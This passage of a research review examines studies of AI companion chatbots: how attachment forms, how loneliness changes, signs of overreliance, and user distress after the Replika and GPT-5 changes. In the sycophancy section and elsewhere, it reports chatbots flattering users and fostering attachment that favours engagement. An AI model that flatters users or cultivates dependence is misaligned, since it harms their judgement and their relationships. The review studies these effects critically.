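Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access for good. Some may have been sorry to finish a paid study, but that would not explain the effect of dose. The feeling of being understood declined in every group, also slightly faster at higher doses.

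At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although this comparison is between separate studies. On average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones.

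Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion may have seemed excessive. This should discourage companies from building extremely clingy chatbots. It also means a company testing versions for engagement would probably settle near the dose that creates the most attachment.

### No gain in health, and little effect of memory

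Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to +0.10). These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects in either direction, unlike Guingrich and Graziano's null result.

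People felt slightly better just after talking to a relationship-seeking model, by 2.5 points on a mood scale, but this advantage also shrank over the month. This fits De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial, where each chat helped but people started the next day feeling much as they would have without it.

The topic of conversation affected health more than the chatbot's manner did. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. People in the emotional group may therefore have missed a small benefit they could have had from talking about something else. This interpretation is tentative because the comparison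 with the single-session group was not randomised.

Emotional conversations also increased reliance, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Over the whole month, people found these conversations less helpful than the policy debates.

Giving the model memory made no significant difference to most measures of appeal, attachment or health, though participants clearly noticed the memory and saw the AI as slightly more of a friend. This is surprising because the theory predicts that a chatbot with knowledge of its user will be harder to replace. One explanation is that relationship-seeking models seem personalised even without memory. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little for shared history to matter, so the result is less informative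 about someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

### Wanting more and liking less

Averages can hide people who respond in opposite ways, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was to measure liking, and sadness at the end of each week to measure wanting. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

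| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less match a pattern psychologists associate with addiction, but they were not necessarily addicted. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so it can include someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12. Sadness also rose in most people as the trial ended. The profile is better understood as a possible early sign, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts later compulsive use.

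Relationship-seeking models made this profile more common. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people must have the exposure for one extra person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with the exposure − share affected without it)

Their estimate was 23, which implies an increase of about 4 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%. Comparing emotional topics with policy debates also gave 23. The estimate fell to 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. That comparison changes both the topic and the model, and implies an increase from roughly 18% to 27%.

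These estimates are less certain than they sound because the researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and so reach statistical significance more easily. The first estimate had a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05, the usual threshold, in a two-sided test. An approximate 95% interval would run from almost no extra cases to one for every 12 people. The combined estimate is more certain, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002.

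The choice of comparison matters here too, because people grew to like the relationship-avoiding models more over time, which kept some of those people out of the profile. Part of the increase may therefore be due to growing liking for a reserved chatbot rather than unhealthy wanting created by a relationship-seeking one. Even so, the difference between the doses comes from random assignment, so it is better causal evidence than the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial.

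### Flattery and willingness to make up

Attachment to a companion could also affect people's relationships by changing how they handle quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

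| Effect of sycophancy, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but half a point is still a noticeable change after one conversation. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the effects. Participants nevertheless rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

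Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more conciliatory. Some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case an apology would not have been the best outcome. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do but didn't check whether they later apologised. The "dependence" in their title refers to trust and willingness to return after one conversation, which is much weaker than dependency.

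Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people liked the more sycophantic chatbot less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants wanted help with decisions, where bad advice can cost money. Someone describing a quarrel may want support, and being told they were right feels good. Conversations like this are much more common with companions than requests for help with decisions, so Cheng and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what companion users will reward.

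### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement about loneliness comes from differences in what the comparison groups did. Companions look best when compared with sitting alone for 15 minutes, which made people lonelier, and worse when compared with texting a fellow student. Doing nothing may be the realistic alternative for someone with nobody to talk to late at night, but not for someone who would otherwise have called a friend. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues mostly compared one chatbot with another, so their null results show that the chatbot's style made little difference to health, but not that a month without any chatbot would have had the same outcome.

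The timing of the questions explains much of the remaining difference between the positive and null findings. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt immediately after a chat, while the longer trials asked at the end of several weeks. A companion can ease loneliness for an evening without changing how many friends a person has. The findings are therefore compatible, as long as nobody treats relief after a chat as evidence of a lasting cure.

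Researchers also mean different things by attachment and habit. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people felt sad and expected to seek AI companionship, and both measures increased. Guingrich and Graziano checked whether people kept using the companion, and most did not. Because people often miss something without going back to it, a trial that followed both feelings and use for several months after the payments stopped would test dependency much better than either study did.

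Most participants in these trials were paid volunteers from the general population or students, and few had sought out a companion. People with a greater need for one may benefit more. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the half who received an AI care robot. In a pilot study of another robot, which had no control group, 15 older adults became less lonely, but a study of a third robot found no statistically significant change. Vulnerable people may also face greater risks. Guingrich and Graziano found no larger social effects among their more vulnerable participants, but the Replika group included only 31 of them.

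The trials are also poorly suited to detecting rare harm. If a companion harmed 1 user in 500, as in the invented example of update B, only about four people in a trial of 2,028 would be harmed. Kirk and colleagues' participants also talked for at most ten minutes on weekdays, while Character.AI's users reportedly average up to 93 minutes a day. Researchers can't ethically assign people to years of heavy use that they suspect is harmful, so evidence about longer periods has to come from people who chose their own companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, followed Character.AI users in surveys about a year apart.

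## Surveys that follow companion users over time

A one-off survey compares different people at a single moment. PsyPost reports on one covering six European countries. In all six, people who used social chatbots showed more psychological distress than people who didn't, and in four, chatbot use was also associated with loneliness. The survey can't show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot use. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people again months later, so they can see which came first and compare people who started with similar wellbeing.

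A panel survey doesn't establish cause either, because researchers didn't assign participants to use companions. Someone whose friends are drifting away might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel lonely by autumn. The survey would record chatbot use before loneliness, even if the chatbot made no difference. But panels include people the trials mostly missed, those who chose a companion and kept using it.

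### A year with Character.AI users

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. All participants had used the app for over a month at the start, and half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore excludes people who tried the app and soon lost interest.

The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, their use of chatbots for companionship, and their willingness to share personal matters with them. The intensity measure combined seven questions, including how much time people spent using chatbots each day, whether chatbots had become part of their routine, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. The wellbeing score combined six further questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support.

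With the other measures held equal, someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use at the start was predicted to be 0.43 standard deviations above average in intensity a year later, 0.32 in companionship use and 0.28 in disclosure. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots also later used them more intensively. That link disappeared when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots.

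These figures show that heavy users tended to keep using the app more than other users did, not that their use increased. Average daily use fell from 2.7 to 2.2 on a scale where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60. Average agreement with feeling "out of touch" after a break from chatbots fell from 3.5 to 2.7 out of 7. Some of the decline is probably because heavy users were less likely to return for the second survey. Still, the averages give no sign that the typical user used chatbots more or became more dependent on them over the year.

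By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, according to a language model that sorted the answers. A finer sorting showed much smaller changes, with the share who described a supportive companion rising from 40.2% to 42.3% and the share who described a romantic partner rising from 3.3% to 3.6%.

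### How the study links use to wellbeing

Intensity at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start and for later use. They did find an indirect link, using a mediation analysis. This method breaks a link into steps and multiplies them:

Indirect link = (early use to later use) × (later use to later wellbeing) = 0.42 × −0.08 ≈ −0.03

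People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who were doing so a year later had slightly lower wellbeing than their starting point would predict. A change of −0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. Leaving out the 108 people who had stopped doubled the figure to −0.06, which is still small. The figure for disclosure was −0.02. For companionship, it was −0.02 and significant when based on people's own descriptions, but not significant when based on their stated main reason.

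Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbot use was displacing time with other people. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these two figures gives another indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing, of about −0.02.

The abstract states that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing, but the coefficients show that contact accounted for less than a third of it (about −0.02 of roughly −0.08). The remaining −0.06 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), which doesn't show that it was zero.

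A bigger difficulty is that the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing in the same survey, while the analysis assumes that chatbot use reduces contact and that reduced contact then lowers wellbeing. The data would look much the same if people whose wellbeing fell during the year went out less and talked to chatbots more. The first survey also didn't ask about in-person contact, so nobody can tell whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people, as displacement requires, or had always seen fewer. A panel needs at least three surveys to measure chatbot use, contact and wellbeing in that order.

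The team tried to address the timing by simulating what each person's use might have been partway through the year. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to those from the start. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one exact assumption about timing, but the simulation can't establish what happened in the months between the surveys.

A small hidden influence could produce links of this size. Suppose a bad year correlates at 0.3 with later chatbot use and at −0.3 with later wellbeing. Use and wellbeing would then correlate at 0.3 × −0.3 = −0.09, about as strongly as in the study, even if neither affected the other. As with heavy use in Fang and colleagues' trial, adjusting for how people felt at the start would not remove this correlation.

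### Who came back for the second survey

The panel lost 63% of its participants, mostly because people had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited and paid them, rather than because they refused. These inactive users made up about 60% of the original sample. This is less worrying than if people had dropped out because of their chatbots, but those who returned still differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of extra intensity at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of extra wellbeing.

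Heavy users who were doing well were therefore the least likely to be in the second survey. If many of them continued to do well, their absence would make heavy use look worse than it is. Severe cases may also be missing, since someone in crisis may not fill in paid questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted the results for it. That helps with differences they measured, but it can't reliably correct for reasons for dropping out that they didn't know about.

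Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey, which covered all 1,182 people, and 4.41 in the second, which covered only those who returned. Those who returned had lower wellbeing to begin with, so the difference between the two averages is not a reliable measure of how life satisfaction changed over a year of chatbot use.

### Disclosure and small social networks

An earlier one-off study by the same group, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, suggests who might be most at risk. The team surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, some of whom also donated their conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Both studies recruited the same kind of user on the same website, so their samples may well overlap, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be with separate samples.

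More intense use at first appeared to go with higher wellbeing, but results differed among intense users. Those who were proud of their chatbot use or found it meaningful did well, while those with few friends or relatives to confide in did badly. The link between intense use and low wellbeing was strongest among people with small social networks who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

The panel's results are also hard to interpret because its intensity score includes a question about being proud to tell people about using chatbots. Someone can score high by spending hours on the app or by feeling good about using it, and these may have opposite links to wellbeing. A study of dependency would do better to measure them separately.

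People who were more willing to share sensitive matters with their chatbots also had lower wellbeing. Stanford HAI calls this striking because confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing. The researchers suspect that a chatbot can't share anything of itself in return and may respond badly to painful subjects. A simpler possibility is that people with painful problems have more to disclose. A one-off survey can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers have not yet used the panel to test whether people with small social networks fare worse over time.

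### Do lonely people seek companions?

The obvious rival to the idea that companions make people lonely is that lonely people look for companions. Researchers can examine both directions together if they measure loneliness and chatbot use repeatedly. A simple version of the analysis uses two equations:

Later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use + everything else

Later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness + everything else

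We should expect d to be positive if lonely people seek out chatbots, and b to be positive if chatbot use makes people lonelier. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would each increase the other.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for links in both directions between loneliness and turning to AI for companionship over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, a category that ranged from companionship to advice on a life decision. The frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year.

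The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Lonelier people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more later became lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore better supported, since it appeared with both measures. The finding that chatbot use makes people lonelier appeared only with the single question. That question may detect changes that the broader, more stable measure misses, because a person can feel isolated for a few months without losing any friends. But answers to a single question also vary more by chance.

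Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory, looking for patterns more than testing one prediction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* goes further, claiming that even small increases in chatbot use affect loneliness. Nobody assigned participants to increase their use, so the data can't establish that the increases affected loneliness.

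The study checked whether major life events were a hidden cause. Participants reported events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, and these did not predict more chatbot use, though a breakup did predict weaker social connection four months later. This makes it less likely that a sudden upheaval explains the whole pattern, but a list of events might miss a slow change, such as a friendship fading or a job becoming more isolating. Some participants also missed surveys, and 979 completed all four.

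The randomised trials mostly found no lasting change in loneliness, which is evidence against a few weeks with a companion doing substantial damage to the average person. Given these results and those of the two panels that ran for a year, the most likely explanation is that much of the gap in loneliness between users and non-users existed before the users started, and that companions may make some of them slightly lonelier. The trials can't rule out a slower effect. Even if loneliness leads people to use companions, the products could still do harm, because a company's heaviest users will then include many people whom a badly designed product could hurt.

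### How quickly attachment forms

The Character.AI panel started too late to show how its participants' attachments began. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave existing companion users a new chatbot to watch a bond form. They first surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions. Then 110 of them began weekly conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which remembered earlier sessions and was instructed to do little more than listen and keep its replies short.

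At first, participants rated the new chatbot fairly similarly to their own companions, probably because they carried over their habits and expectations. In the second week, the gap widened on 16 of 22 measures, including attachment. It then narrowed, and by the fourth week the difference in attachment was no longer significant.

Hwang and colleagues describe this as convergence from the third week, but nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly in the fourth. People rated the new chatbot about 0.8 points lower than their companion on how irreplaceable it was, apparently on a seven-point scale, and 0.6 points lower on how troubled they would be to lose it. Only 84 people remained by then, and those who left may have been the ones who disliked the new chatbot. The study also had no comparison group of people without companions, who might have felt nothing for the new chatbot.

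Nobody had optimised this chatbot for engagement, yet experienced users grew attached to it after a few conversations. Commercial optimisation therefore can't fully explain users' attachment to companion products. The feelings that would make a companion hard to give up stayed weaker. That fits the theory that shared history makes a companion difficult to replace, although Kirk and colleagues' trial found little effect of memory over a similar period.

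The initial survey also illustrates how little a mediation analysis can prove by itself. The team tested 840 chains leading from how people saw their companion to outcomes such as attachment and withdrawal. Nearly all were statistically significant, and about half remained significant when the team swapped the two middle steps. People who feel strongly about a companion tend to give high answers to every question about it, so their answers fit many different causal explanations.

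Older studies show that people do not always become attached to chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot, over three weeks. Participants liked it less and confided in it less as time went on. Another study followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks, who said they became attached partly because they found it understanding and nonjudgmental. Much of the difference is probably because Replika was a better chatbot, but the two studies also had different participants.

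### Signs of addiction, and of benefit

Persistent use is not enough to show dependency. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions and matched the harms that people described to six signs of behavioural addiction:

- the companion dominates the person's thoughts and daily life
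- they use it to regulate their mood
- they need more of it over time
- they become distressed without it
- it damages their relationships or goals
- they try to quit and fail

The signs varied with the companion's role. Posts about romantic partners often described strong attachment (15%) and using the companion to manage mood (38%). Posts about coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) more often described disruption to daily life and relationships, although these roles sound healthier. The coaches may have caused the disruption, but people whose lives are already disrupted also have more reason to want a coach.

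The researchers inferred the signs from people's posts and diagnosed nobody, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Most of the posts came from a single Replika community, and those from the large Character.AI community were a sample of its more popular posts, which may be more dramatic than ordinary experience. The study also didn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether the signs worsened or went away by themselves.

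The same posts described 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms. The benefits included emotional support, help with tasks and personal growth. De Freitas and colleagues likewise found evidence in app reviews that companions relieve loneliness, although people who write reviews are no more typical of users than people who post on Reddit. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found both beneficial and harmful changes in users' social media posts: more expression of grief and more attention to other people, but also more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users said they had felt validated and had rehearsed social situations with their companions, though some accounts also suggested overreliance and withdrawal. Rehearsal could increase someone's contact with other people rather than displace it.

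A quarter of those who answered the second Character.AI survey had stopped using the app (108 people). Users who had come for companionship or disclosed a great deal were no more likely to continue than anyone else. Only intensity of use made a clear difference, with each standard deviation increase roughly doubling the odds of continuing. The true share who stopped may be below a quarter, since intense users were also harder to reach. The figure also doesn't distinguish people who lost interest and deleted the app from those who quit only after several attempts.

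### What the longitudinal studies leave out

*A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi, 2026) summarises a review by Pi and Rosco Hunter that found 17 longitudinal studies. Most used the label "longitudinal", but none defined it, and few tracked how people changed during the study instead of comparing the beginning with the end. Study lengths also vary widely. The Mitsuku study lasted three weeks, Hwang and colleagues' study four weeks, the Replika study 12 weeks, and the two large panels about a year.

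Surveying users only at the start and end of a year can miss the pattern that matters most for dependency, in which a companion helps at first and then gradually crowds out other people. A user's wellbeing could rise for two months and then fall back to where it started. Monthly surveys would show both changes, and whether use increased before or after wellbeing dropped.

Pi and Hunter found little research on whether months of agreement from a companion leave people less able to handle friction with others, or on whether companions support human relationships or replace them. They also found little research on children, older adults or people with mental health conditions. They want researchers to register their plans in advance, recruit more varied participants and agree on what counts as longitudinal.

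The panels also lack data on product changes, which are directly relevant to commercial incentives. Zhang and colleagues could not see when Character.AI changed its models, moderation or design, so they can't tell whether a change affected the people they were following. A panel that recorded which version each person was using could compare users before and after an update, but researchers would need the company's help.

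## Conversation records and users' reactions to model changes

Conversation records show what users and chatbots wrote to each other, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Researchers have also studied how users react when a company changes a chatbot they are attached to, which the panel surveys could not do.

### Separating overreliance from harm

Nguyen and colleagues developed the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, a two-part checklist for analysing chatbot conversations. One part lists 14 behaviours that may be signs of emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether a feeling is justified. The other lists 35 harms, such as loneliness, lost confidence and damage to a relationship. A harm counted only if something in the conversation tied it to the AI, so telling a chatbot about a miserable week at work was not enough. Keeping the two parts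 separate lets researchers test whether overreliance and harm occur together instead of assuming that they do.

They applied the list to 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated, after removing 41 that were purely storytelling. Three to five people coded each history, and a label counted if most of them agreed on it. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but only 9.8% of users' messages contained one. Harm appeared in 12 histories, or 10.5%.

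Much of the 63.2% reflects mild behaviour. In 58 of the 72 histories with any overreliance behaviour, the user treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which could mean only asking about its life as a spy. Feeling less alone is also one of the 14 behaviours, although it is the main benefit companions are supposed to offer. The behaviours closest to dependency were very rare. Users said five times that they did not need to talk to anyone else, and the coders found one instance of compulsive return.

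The behaviours were also concentrated in a few people. Five histories contained 60.7% of all the messages that showed overreliance. Among histories with at least one such message, the median number was four.

These figures can't show how common overreliance is among users in general. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their conversations, and they may differ from those who refused. Among the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, the median history covered only a few hours, so most of the records were too short to show whether anything built up over months.

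### How behaviours compound

One woman, P12 in the study, used a chatbot named Gackt as a confidant, friend and adviser. She told it about her boyfriend and her fear of losing him, and said it made her sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. She asked for advice about the relationship and warned Gackt that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. She also suggested that she and Gackt date instead. She was hurt by a reply that blamed her difficulties on her own emotional patterns, but she kept asking Gackt for advice.

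Most of these behaviours would mean little alone, since plenty of people tell a chatbot about a boyfriend, but together they are more worrying. Because this user feels she has nobody else, she has no second opinion to compare with the chatbot's, and she is letting it influence whether she keeps one of her human relationships. If that relationship ended, she would have even fewer people to turn to. Nguyen and colleagues quote her messages by theme rather than in order, so the quotes don't show whether her reliance grew, and her loneliness may well have come first.

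Other cases include clear benefits. P1 told her chatbot partner that it had helped keep her alive, and the chatbot encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she also felt guilty about not spending more time with it. P11's chatbot advised her to talk to other people about her problems, and she said doing so had helped.

The taxonomy doesn't separate behaviour from harm as cleanly as intended. Emotional dependence on the AI is listed as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so it is unsurprising that the coders often found them together. Dependency was the second most common harm, after negative emotions.

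### Detecting the behaviours automatically

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three open language models could find each behaviour. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that were correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best result for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Histories containing it | Best F1 |
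|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgements | 13 | 0.93 |
| Taking on emotions from it | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress when it fails to play its role | 8 | 0.77 |
| Distress after conflict with it | 6 | 0.78 |
| Saying that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 0.96 |
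| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 | 0.00 |
| Feeling less alone | 4 | 1.00 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress about the bond itself | 2 | 0.96 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 0.00 |

Twelve of the 14 behaviours were detected satisfactorily by the researchers' standard. The results somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the researchers picked the best of many model and prompt combinations on the same data, and the examples of several behaviours came from only a few people. The two behaviours that no model detected are among the most relevant to dependency. More examples might help with one of them, but the other, compulsive return, would probably be easier to detect from when someone opens the app, which companies already record.

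A larger share of the detectors' flags would also be false in real use than in the tests. One test message in five showed the behaviour, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full data showed dependence on the AI for comfort. If a detector finds 78% of those messages in the test and 78% of its flags are correct, it wrongly flags about 5.4% of the other messages. At those rates, it would flag about 110 of 10,000 ordinary messages correctly and 530 wrongly, so about five flags in six would be false. The true share may be lower, because half of the other test messages showed a different overreliance behaviour and were harder to tell apart from the target behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting only on recurring patterns, and gently at first, for example by asking users what they think before offering advice.

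### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

Donated chats cover a small number of volunteers, but a company can study its users without donations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations for the half of the OpenAI and MIT research that used chat logs. To protect privacy, a language model, rather than a person, checked the conversations for signs such as users seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

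The team focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them had most of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers followed these users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but a small group showed them more and more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

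Emotional use is so concentrated that an average can easily hide harm to a few users. The figures may also be out of date, because OpenAI began collecting the data in late 2024, before its overly agreeable update of April 2025. Voice conversations triggered most of the detectors three to ten times as often as text conversations.

### What 0.15% of users means

A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of all weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The same share of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million, though OpenAI has since changed its models and the share may have changed too.

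The percentage depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI looked for concerning use, such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night but never mentions friends, work or sleep might not count, because nothing in the conversation shows that the habit harms them. Nguyen and colleagues' list would include a user who simply treats the chatbot as a companion. Their figure of 63.2% is so much higher partly for that reason, and partly because they studied companion apps and whole chat histories.

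The 0.15% figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom don't use it as a companion. If one in fifty did, and all the flagged users were in that group, the share among companion users would be 7.5%.

Detection errors can also have a large effect on such a small percentage. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. If 0.1% of users truly fit the definition, and the detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.15% of users, and nearly half of the 1.2 million people would be false alarms. The detector could also miss many people whose attachment is harming them. The estimate covers a single week, so it doesn't show whether the same people are flagged every week or many more are flagged over a year.

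OpenAI also estimates that an update cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. That estimate relies on the company's own standard, which involves judgement. When clinicians rated replies to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Two changes that users did not choose

In February 2023, Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic roleplay after an order from Italy's data protection authority. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes companions that had flirted one day and answered with "let's change the subject" the next. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and many users found the new model colder.

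These changes are natural experiments, because the company decided when they happened. People who seek out companions may already be lonely, but that can't explain a sudden change in how they write just after an update. De Freitas and other researchers examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The Harvard Gazette gives the main results:

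| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

After Replika's change, negative posts on its forum were above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days. Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak* reports that Replika users mostly expressed sadness, while anger and surprise were more common among ChatGPT users. The stronger reaction to Replika's change fits its role as a companion, but the two changes differed in other ways. Replika removed a sexual feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance.

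The percentages are shares of posts, not of people. If a forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, about 400 extra negative posts would raise the negative share to 38%, and 40 upset users could write those by posting ten times each. Reddit users are also likely to be more attached to their companions than most users are. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that average users would probably react in the same direction but less strongly, though nobody has tested that prediction with these data.

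### Grief, attachment and harm

People grieve for friends and pets that were good for them, so grief after an update shows that users were attached but not that the attachment was harming them. Harvard's D^3 Institute lists four signs of attachment from psychology: staying close to someone, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. Users' posts after an update are good evidence of distress but much weaker evidence of whether users had that security, which would be a benefit and would help to distinguish a healthy bond from dependency.

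Someone who was addicted to a companion would also be upset to lose it, so users' later wellbeing would be more informative than their first reaction. If former users were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends six months after the loss, the companion had probably been holding them back. If they were still lonelier than they had been with it, it had probably been helping. The forum data stop after 30 days and don't cover sleep or friendships.

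The distress is still a harm, whatever the relationship was like. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that it may be an expected response to a sudden withdrawal of support, and treats the distress partly as a consumer protection issue. Users seem to recognise the risk. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports on a survey of 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable, while those who saw their companion as capable of emotion reported both better wellbeing and more vulnerability.

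### Why companies keep a model people love

Both companies partly reversed their changes. In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February 2023 return to the old version, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. De Freitas and colleagues expect closeness to a companion to raise engagement and retention, but also to worsen the backlash when a company disrupts that closeness. Either effect gives a company a reason to keep a popular model unchanged.

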